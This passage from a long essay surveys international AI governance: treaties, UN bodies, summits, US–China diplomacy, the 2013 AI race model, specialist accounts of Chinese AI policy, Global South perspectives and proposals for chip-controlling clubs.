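The Council of Europe, an organisation of forty-six states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. The treaty commits parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by member states of the Council. Each party can choose how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply the treaty to national security. By Abbott and Snidal's measure, the treaty is binding but imprecise, and no outside body has the power to enforce it.

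States at the UN have chosen to discuss AI rather than regulate it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues had proposed.

China and the United States both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and governments planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before they met in France. Belfield was counting on those thresholds to become his agency's first standards. The Paris summit's declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. India hosted the next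 summit a year later.

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi went somewhat further after meeting in Washington in September 2026, announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, and the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue".

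An emergency line between governments was one of the eleven ideas that Green-Lowe said nobody had worked out in detail. Political scientists would expect this kind of agreement to come first, because each side gains from a warning and neither has to let inspectors in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This task for the dialogue is more difficult, as Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz describes, suggests. Cooperation on the more complex nuclear safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

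Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said both leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

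Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. At the gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position allows a hotline and talks between the two governments, but not an agency with inspectors. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported.

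## China: what the race models assumed and what specialists found

The United States and China can only reach agreements about AI that fit what each wants from it. The early AI governance community often thought of the two countries as racing each other. Its mathematical model of such a race dates from 2013, four years before China published a national AI plan.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

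Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is 1, giving up all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible gap in capability between teams. The higher µ is, the more capability matters relative to giving up precautions. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

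Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, where neither knows how capable anyone is, each team wins half the time if both choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But the cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects are equal when s is 0.5, so both teams take half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams the rule is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

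The result changes if everyone can see everyone's capability. Suppose the same two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The leader can then afford a safety level of only 0.2, which is the size of its lead. If it took more care, the other team could overtake it by taking less. The chance of disaster is 80% in this example, and 67% on average over all possible leads. The formulas give these chances of disaster for some other cases:

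| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these cases, the race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other, when there are fewer of them, and when skill matters more. It is also safer when the teams know less, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

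### From teams to states

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about teams throughout and mentioned nations only once, in a passage about building trust. They also called the model simple and listed ways to refine it. The journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. Later researchers chose their own players. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries and allows that self-interest could lead both sides to a moratorium. Later users are therefore partly to blame for treating China as a team. But Shulman had written about states seeking AI for military strength in 2009, so it was easy to replace the teams with governments.

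That step treats each state as a unitary actor. The head of a laboratory can largely decide how much testing it does, but a government has to get ministries, provinces and companies to do it. The step also assumes that each state has a single goal, although governments want growth, jobs and political control as well, and that both states recognise the same finish line. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a particular weapon. She also cites a 2022 study by Joslyn Barnhart that used the space race to show how prestige drives technological competition, a motive the 2013 model leaves out.

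More recent models change some of the results even when the players really are single decision-makers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continuously choose a speed, from a pause to a full race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so companies with the same interests could do either, depending on what each expects of the other. If governments behave at all like these companies, a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a race that neither side wanted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a race of this kind, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that ignorance was safer, so the 2013 result alone is not enough to justify a policy of secrecy.

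### What Ding found in Chinese sources

The first detailed correction came from the same institute. For *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) translated Chinese texts on AI policy, collected statistics and talked to people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published the report in March 2018, five months before Dafoe's research programme. Ding thanked Dafoe, Brundage, Flynn and Garfinkel for their comments, so the founders had a specialist's account of China early in their work on governance.

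Ding set out to correct four misconceptions about AI in China. Many foreigners thought Chinese AI policy began with the national plan of July 2017, although a 2016 plan for new industries had already ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks, and Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. They also saw the policy as a single programme run from the top, although agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. The other two misconceptions were that China was winning and that hardly anyone there discussed safety.

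Ding found a lively argument in China about AI safety. A 2017 book by researchers at Tencent and a government think tank discussed the principles that Western researchers had agreed at Asilomar, and called for "strong regulations" on AI. At its launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said people should embrace AI rather than worry about it excessively, while another legal scholar wanted to deal with the problems in advance. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed the subject. The founders' circle had few chances to hear these views in person, because only one of the more than 150 people at Asilomar worked at a Chinese institution.

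To test whether China was winning, Ding estimated each country's share of the world's AI resources under four headings and averaged the results.

| Driver of AI development | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
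| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | | 17% | 33% |

Of the four drivers, China led only in data, which a senior executive at the Chinese search company Baidu considered the most important. Ding replied that for the countries to be equal, data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers (5.2 times, according to his own figures).

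Ding's index is sensitive to the choice of measures. China received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, against 38% for the United States. If that share is the only measure of the commercial sector, China's average becomes 23 and the United States' becomes 32. The number of phone users is also a crude measure of data. Ding called the index a first estimate. It supports his claim that China was behind in 2018, but it is little help in judging how long China would stay behind.

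He thought it a reasonable hypothesis that China saw AI partly as a contest with the United States, but he found that its main immediate motive was economic benefit.

### Provinces and ministries

China scholars had been describing a divided state for decades before anyone modelled an AI race. Zeng (2020) applied their work to AI in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. The market reforms that began in the late 1970s gave provinces the main responsibility for economic growth, and provinces now compete for investment, skilled workers and support from Beijing. Central leaders issue broad slogans, which local officials interpret to suit themselves. When a local experiment succeeds, Beijing may make it national policy.

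Zeng found that fourteen provinces had issued twenty AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan. All fourteen issued more afterwards. Many of these continued earlier plans, even though the provinces seemed to be following orders. Giving a plan a new label could attract money from the central government. Zeng concluded that the national plan adopted what provinces were already doing.

Some of his evidence is only loosely about AI, such as Guangdong's plan for "intelligent manufacturing", his main example of a province that acted early. He also goes too far in calling global geopolitics largely irrelevant, since he quotes President Xi describing AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. But Xi can want that while a provincial governor mainly wants a new industrial park, and a model with one decision-maker can't represent both aims.

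Ministries also compete with each other. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces how their influence shifted from 2017. The Ministry of Science and Technology led at first and promoted AI with little regulation. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content, became dominant. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media while the government disciplined big technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, gained influence. It is listed second among the signatories of the 2023 rules for generative AI, ahead of five other agencies. Chinese officials watch this order closely because it affects budgets and careers.

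Those rules were also openly debated. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft requiring all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. Chinese scholars held meetings and published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published that June, Ding predicted that officials would weaken the draft, because they had done the same with earlier rules on storing data. A model in which China simply chooses its level of caution would have given no reason to expect a change within three months.

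Singer and Sheehan explain the whole period as a cycle. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they use technology to promote growth, and when they feel strong, they tighten control. The explanation fits well, but it is based on three completed periods whose boundaries Singer and Sheehan drew afterwards. Confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy also rose and fell together until 2025, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones, while the economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know whether growth or control would now come first.

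Competition among ministries also affects diplomacy. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss AI safety. The Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign-policy officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

### The race story in Washington

American companies and officials kept describing China as a single competitor. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, traces that story to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He said his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that limits on technology such as facial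 recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same argument against SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

People in the founders' network who worried about catastrophic risk also helped build the case for beating China that technology companies then used against safety laws. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at FHI, later worked for the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Transformer cites reporting by *Wired* that traces the chip export controls of October 2022 to a few officials, Matheny among them, who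 had links to the White House science office and the Washington-based Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded.

The idea of an AI race with China can support opposite policies because nobody has agreed on what winning means. Biden's officials used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which became an argument for selling chips to China.

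Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Armstrong and colleagues thanked in 2013 for discussing their model, co-wrote the article with two others. He now calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article shows convincingly that companies profited from the story, but companies can also profit from a correct warning, and whether this one is correct depends on what Beijing wants.

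### Does Beijing want general AI?

Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the American sense or AI with many uses. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed its development in the spring of 2023. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a follow-up article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* a couple of months later contrasted it with single-task AI and said it was at an early stage.

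The fullest case that Beijing is in the race also draws on Chinese documents. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces the term "general AI" through eight years of policy. The 2017 plan already listed general AI theory as a research topic. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and the city's 2023 measures included "exploring new paths" towards it. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson argues that frontier research and wide use of AI support each other, so evidence of one doesn't count against the other.

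Researchers at CSET agree with much of this in several papers. *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found a substantial body of work on technologies that might lead to general AI. *Wuhan's AI Development* states outright that China and the United States are in a race to build general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls it a key goal of research in both countries. According to CSET, China supports several routes at once, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. A small Chinese budget for large language models would therefore understate the country's ambitions for general AI.

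These sources show that Chinese scientists and some governments want general AI, but they are weaker evidence of a national race. The passages Johnson quotes from the industry ministry's June 2025 meeting mention general-purpose models, and those from the August 2025 "AI+" plan mention agents and models for science. He calls the capabilities in the plan "AGI-adjacent". According to Transformer, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and mostly concerns using AI throughout the economy. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, does include a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI, but with no deadline.

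Spending is also hard to interpret. Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI equipment, or $17.5 billion a year, whereas Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies announced a combined $650 billion for 2026. Someone who thinks China is racing can attribute the difference to American export controls. In a debate ChinaTalk staged between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, often underused clusters, when a government that was racing would have pooled them. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger on the evidence available in early 2025.

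A better test came when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips. Brookings reports that Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry. This counts against the idea that China was sprinting for AGI, since a state doing so would have taken every chip it could get. China could still be preparing for a long contest with the United States, in which case it might well refuse the chips so that Washington could not cut it off later.

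Chinese companies have come much closer to the frontier than many specialists expected. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power, although American companies accuse Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of training on the answers of American models. Some Chinese founders speak of AGI as fervently as founders in California do. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng calls it "our destination". Since DeepSeek's success, provincial officials have reportedly screened its investors, and some of its staff have reportedly handed in their passports, so parts of the state do treat the technology as a strategic asset.

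The Chinese government also has worries about AI that don't fit the idea of a race. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes rising fear of unemployment caused by AI, which seems to extend to senior party officials. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race story powerful but misleading, because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The two accounts imply different values of e in the 2013 model. It would be close to 1 if Chinese leaders thought that whoever reached AGI first would dominate everyone else, but much lower if they see AI as something like electricity, where coming second is a disappointment.

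### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in proposing a strategy for superpowers in an AI race. Schmidt had chaired the national security commission, and Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". As Hatz summarises it, their central idea, "mutual assured AI malfunction", adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power could attack the other's most important AI infrastructure, and the threat might deter either from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. The rest of the strategy would make the United States more competitive and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

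Deterrence of this kind is attractive after the disappointments of AI diplomacy because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. But the arithmetic of treaty inspections also applies here. The threat deters only if p is greater than G/(G + L), where p is now the chance that a rival both notices a bid for dominance and stops it, G is the gain if the bid succeeds, and L is the loss if the rival sabotages it. If a rival notices four in five bids and stops four in five of those, p is 0.64. That is enough only if G is less than about 1.8 times L, and a government that expects to dominate the world would probably put G much higher.

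The usual objections to nuclear comparisons are especially strong here. Hatz replies that such comparisons supply useful concepts, but this supports studying deterrence more than making a particular threat. A threat works only if the other side's project is visible, a government controls it, and both sides understand which actions would provoke an attack.

Each of these conditions is harder to meet with China. A company or province might start a project that Beijing did not order, and Washington would have to decide whom to hold responsible. The vulnerability may also not be mutual. American companies concentrate chips in very large data centres, whereas Chinese chips were spread over many smaller sites in early 2025. Attacking a data centre also would not affect copies of an open model that anyone can download. Ambiguous terms are more dangerous when a misreading might trigger an attack.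 An analyst who always translates *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI could mistake a programme to make factories smarter for a bid to dominate the world.

A supporter could answer that the threat of sabotage doesn't depend on China racing now. It only has to deter whichever government is tempted to try first, which at present is more likely to be the American one. The largest training runs also use so much electricity that a rival would find them hard to miss, as Belfield argued about inspections. That is a good answer on detection, but the case for sabotage also depends on what a data centre's owners intend to train there, which a satellite image of its size can't reveal.

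### The model after thirteen years

The assumption that a country is a unitary actor has failed most clearly. Ding, Zeng, and Singer and Sheehan all found that China's provinces, ministries and companies have different aims. Johnson, who sees far more central direction, also shows local governments taking up general AI before the national government made it an explicit priority. The research Zeng cites on China's fragmented state goes back to the 1980s and earlier, so a China specialist could have raised the objection in 2013. This is a disciplinary gap, though it lies less with the paper, which was about teams, than with the people who later applied its model to countries. The assumption of a single goal fails for the same reasons.

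The link between falling behind and taking less care has held up better. In the model, a team that knows it is less capable chooses less safety. China behaved roughly like this after ChatGPT, when it softened its rules to help its companies catch up. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those made in Seoul, and in March 2025 regulators adopted new labelling rules. The resemblance is imperfect because Chinese regulation has mostly aimed to control information, while the model is about preventing disasters. In Washington, David Sacks said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so the release can't have caused the decision, but Sacks was using the reasoning that Armstrong and colleagues had worried about.

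The specialists were better at explaining how China is governed than at forecasting what its companies would build. Ding said in 2023 that open-source techniques were not available to Chinese companies, and expected China to struggle to spread AI through its economy. By early 2026, Chinese models had more cumulative downloads than American ones on sites such as Hugging Face, and CSET considered China ahead in spreading AI through society. Zeng's 2020 claim that analysts vastly exaggerated China's progress also looks wrong now. These errors don't mean the race models were right to treat China as a single actor, but they are a reason not to treat area specialists as authorities on technology.

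Specialists who read the same documents in Chinese still disagree about whether AI competition has a single finish line and whether Beijing is racing towards it, so founders who got this wrong were not overlooking something the experts had settled. In a later Carnegie article, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang describe official pushback in China against calls for an AI slowdown, but find that technology and policy circles there are sceptical of the idea rather than hostile to it, much like their American counterparts. A national project that gathered China's best chips and researchers in one place would be the clearest sign of a sprint, but Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

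## Countries outside the US–China pair

About 190 other countries would have to live with the result of an AI race between the US and China. Specialists on Africa, Asia and Latin America complain that early proposals for governing AI assumed these countries would build nothing important and accept whatever rules the leaders made. Many of these specialists write about the Global South, the usual name for the mostly poorer countries of those regions. In 2022 Cecil Abungu, a legal scholar in Nairobi and Cambridge, gave a talk on longtermist AI governance from a Global South perspective. He spoke at a summer school of the Legal Priorities Project, a group that studies how law can protect future generations.

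Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) made the complaint most fully a year later, in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* They found that nearly all work on preventing an AI catastrophe concerned the United States, China and Europe. As an example, they cited a 2023 recruitment notice in which Open Philanthropy preferred candidates who knew AI policy in the US, the EU, Britain or China. They knew the field from inside, and Ben Garfinkel of the Oxford group helped them shape the paper. Belfield commented on a draft.

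The founders' circle did think about people in poor countries, but mostly as recipients of AI's benefits. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued in 2018 that everyone alive should get a share of the benefits of superintelligence, because everyone would bear the risk. Ho and colleagues wanted an international body to bring advanced AI to underserved societies. When Dafoe asked who would have to give something up to create a powerful AI agency, he asked about the great powers. The 2013 race model has no players outside the race. Ho and colleagues did ask how to persuade other states to join, but one of their main tools was to cut off refusing states' access to markets and computing power.

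People outside Oxford had the same habit. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2024), policymakers often treat the Global South as a market of users rather than an equal partner in making and governing AI, and many governments there see themselves the same way.

### Taking part without having power

Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised a different group of institutions, including the OECD, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum, which already invited people from poorer countries to their meetings. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) borrowed the term "paradox of participation" from development studies. It describes how an organisation can include more people from Africa or Latin America without giving them more control over its agenda, money or decisions.

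Part of her evidence is about who writes the rules. By one inventory, 58% of AI policy and ethics frameworks came from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa. The rest is about harms those frameworks neglect. Companies hire low-paid workers in poor countries to label data, and some test products where the law is weak. Cambridge Analytica, for example, worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before it used its methods in Western ones. Many African countries have no national data centre, so servers abroad hold sensitive information about their people.

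Png wants governance bodies to give three formal roles to governments, researchers and civil society groups from the Global South. They would challenge rules that exclude them, as the Nubian Rights Forum did when it sued Kenya's government over a digital identity system. They would help decide what counts as a harm, since an identity card can mean something different in South Africa, where the apartheid state used a population register to segregate people by race. They would also offer other ways of governing, such as local ownership of data and diplomatic coalitions like the Group of 77.

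The Kenyan case also shows a difficulty with Png's plan, because the government was the defendant and would fill any seat an AI agency gave Kenya. Png acknowledges that states and citizens often want different things, but she doesn't say who should speak for a country when they do. Her sources offer much stronger evidence of exclusion and harm than evidence that her three roles would reduce either. She also mentions runaway AI only in passing, so she doesn't explain to readers worried about catastrophe why a treaty would fail without these countries.

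*Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, reaches a similar conclusion from Latin America. Drawing on a series of events with about 120 speakers and more than 500 participants, it concludes that companies and governments of the Global North had captured the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris, and that civil society's role was largely symbolic. People who attend such events are likely to be critics already, so the paper is better evidence of what activists think than of who made the decisions at the summits.

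### Four ways a bystander could matter

Abungu and colleagues accept the founders' worry about catastrophe and argue that if one country with loose rules is enough for a dangerous system to emerge, it matters which countries could host such a system. They make four claims.

The boldest claim is that some of these countries could train very capable models themselves. India had built eighteen supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, and the best, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. But the Indian government rated the combined system at 410 petaflops for AI work, or 4.1 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 would have taken almost four years. Data centres owned by foreign companies are a more plausible route, since Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over ten years. But Abungu and colleagues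 concede that American law would remain the main control on American companies, wherever they train.

Abungu and colleagues' claim about labour is weaker. Developers improve models by having people compare answers, and one contractor paid Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day for labelling. Kenya could regulate that work, but a company can move it to another country. AI systems have also begun to do some of the judging, a possibility that Abungu and colleagues raise.

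The claim about open models has held up best. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it cheaply, so a rule that binds only the original developer misses much of the risk. By one count, software developers in India contributed about 24% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than developers in the US and more than those in the EU and Britain combined. Abungu and colleagues want people who modify the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. They admit that most of these countries lack agencies capable enough for this.

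Their last claim is about diplomacy. A 1994 trade agreement required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least twenty years. As HIV spread, African countries and seventeen others submitted a joint paper in June 2001. That November, WTO members affirmed that governments could license copies of patented drugs without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they let countries without factories import such copies. India had a comparable success at the Paris climate talks of 2015. It pressed for heavier duties on rich countries, and the agreement says they "should" take the lead in cutting emissions. The final draft said "shall", but the American delegation insisted on "should" so that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval.

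Both bodies work by consensus, so a large group of poor countries could hold out for concessions. Chip-producing states can agree on export controls among themselves without those countries' consent. The diplomatic record is therefore a good guide to what these countries could do at the UN, but not to what they could do about export controls.

These countries also might not use their influence to make AI safer. Abungu and colleagues warn that governments may come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, and then support weak international rules and lax laws at home. They recommend including these countries in the talks early and informing their officials about the risks.

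### A club that controls the chips

A Carnegie Endowment (2024) article on export policy describes a "strategy of control", which would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposed a more generous club. He starts from the fact that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them.

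Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, sharing the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keeping chips, large-scale cloud computing and dangerous models from non-members. The benefits might include subsidised use of the best models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Most states willing to accept these commitments could join. A member that broke the rules could lose access to the hardware and software.

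An outside country's decision to join the club depends on what it could get elsewhere. Let B be the value of the club's benefits to the country, R the burden of obeying its rules, and O the value of what the country could get outside the club from Chinese suppliers, open models and its own industry. The country gains by joining if B − R is greater than O. If B is 10, R is 3 and O is 4, it should join. If China improves its offer until O is 8, the country stays out unless the club raises B above 11.

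A country outside the club can also bargain over joining. Suppose the club would lose 5 if the country stayed out, because companies could move risky training there. The club should then be willing to give up to 5 more to bring it in. Unlike a small country with no data centres, India or the United Arab Emirates can bargain this way.

After joining, a member can save R by ignoring the rules, but if the others catch it, they withdraw whatever benefits they can. Let p again be the chance of being caught, and k the share of B that the member keeps even if caught. A member can expect to gain by cheating when R is greater than p(1 − k)B. With the same numbers and p at 0.5, a member that would keep a fifth of the benefits expects to lose 4 by cheating and saves only 3, so it obeys. If it would keep four-fifths, it expects to lose only 1, so it cheats.

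Access to a model over the internet has a low k because the club can switch it off, while chips already delivered have a high k. The benefits that are safest for the club to give are the ones that leave recipients most dependent, and Png objects to that dependence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help partners get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. O'Keefe recognizes the problem and says that benefits must both empower the recipients and survive their defection, but he leaves the design open. He wants the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" in deciding what the benefits should be, a larger role than earlier proposals offered them.

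Hatz points out that clubs of this kind risk dividing the world into ranks, and critics made the same charge against the nuclear regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign, and tested a device in 1974. The nuclear suppliers then formed a group to restrict exports, which cut India off from most foreign reactors and fuel. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India, although it had still not signed the treaty and had kept its bombs. A government thinking of staying out of an AI club could reasonably conclude that a large country can refuse to join and still eventually get much of what it wanted.

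In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried something close to an AI club. Its "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under American arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips. The rest, including India, Singapore and some NATO members, faced limits, which for most were roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Nury Turkel of the Hudson Institute reported that chipmakers and security analysts thought the system could not be enforced. The rule rewarded companies and governments for protecting chips and models from theft, but had no programme for sharing benefits with poorer countries. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before most of it would have taken effect.

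### Where the computing power is

The counterargument is that most countries are bystanders for now. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued some 500 AI supercomputers and found in April 2025 that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may hide more than American ones, but no plausible correction would give the rest of the world a large share. Oxford researchers estimated the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. On these figures, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training even if no other country joined.

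That advantage lasts only as long as a dangerous capability takes a lot of computing power. If the amount needed keeps falling tenfold every two years, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing capacity is about two years behind, and one with a hundredth is about four. By early 2026 the Indian government's AI programme offered researchers and companies about 38,000 AI chips. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis in 2025. If India could pool all its chips and they were as fast as xAI's, it would be less than a year and a half behind that site. The real gap is longer, because several cloud companies hold India's chips and many users share them. Still, a pact between two or three powers would have only a few years to bring in countries like India.

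### Bargaining, voting and hosting

The Gulf states bargained with their money and cheap energy. In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved sales to one Emirati and one Saudi company, allowing each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security conditions. Few countries in Africa or Latin America have anything similar to offer.

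Poorer countries have more weight at the UN, where each country has one vote. In 2024 its advisory body on AI looked at seven international initiatives and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important work. The General Assembly's scientific panel can have at most two members of the same nationality, so the United States and China cannot fill it. 117 countries voted to appoint its members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can assess evidence but can't make rules, which probably made it easier for so many governments to agree.

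India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South. Global Network Initiative's *Mapping Faultlines* distinguishes participating from setting the agenda, and India clearly set the agenda. Britain had called its 2023 meeting a "safety" summit. India called its own an "impact" summit and gave much of the programme to development and wider access to AI, which is close to the shift in priorities that Abungu and colleagues had worried about. Some 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States and Britain, both of which had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration's commitments were voluntary, and the head of the American delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

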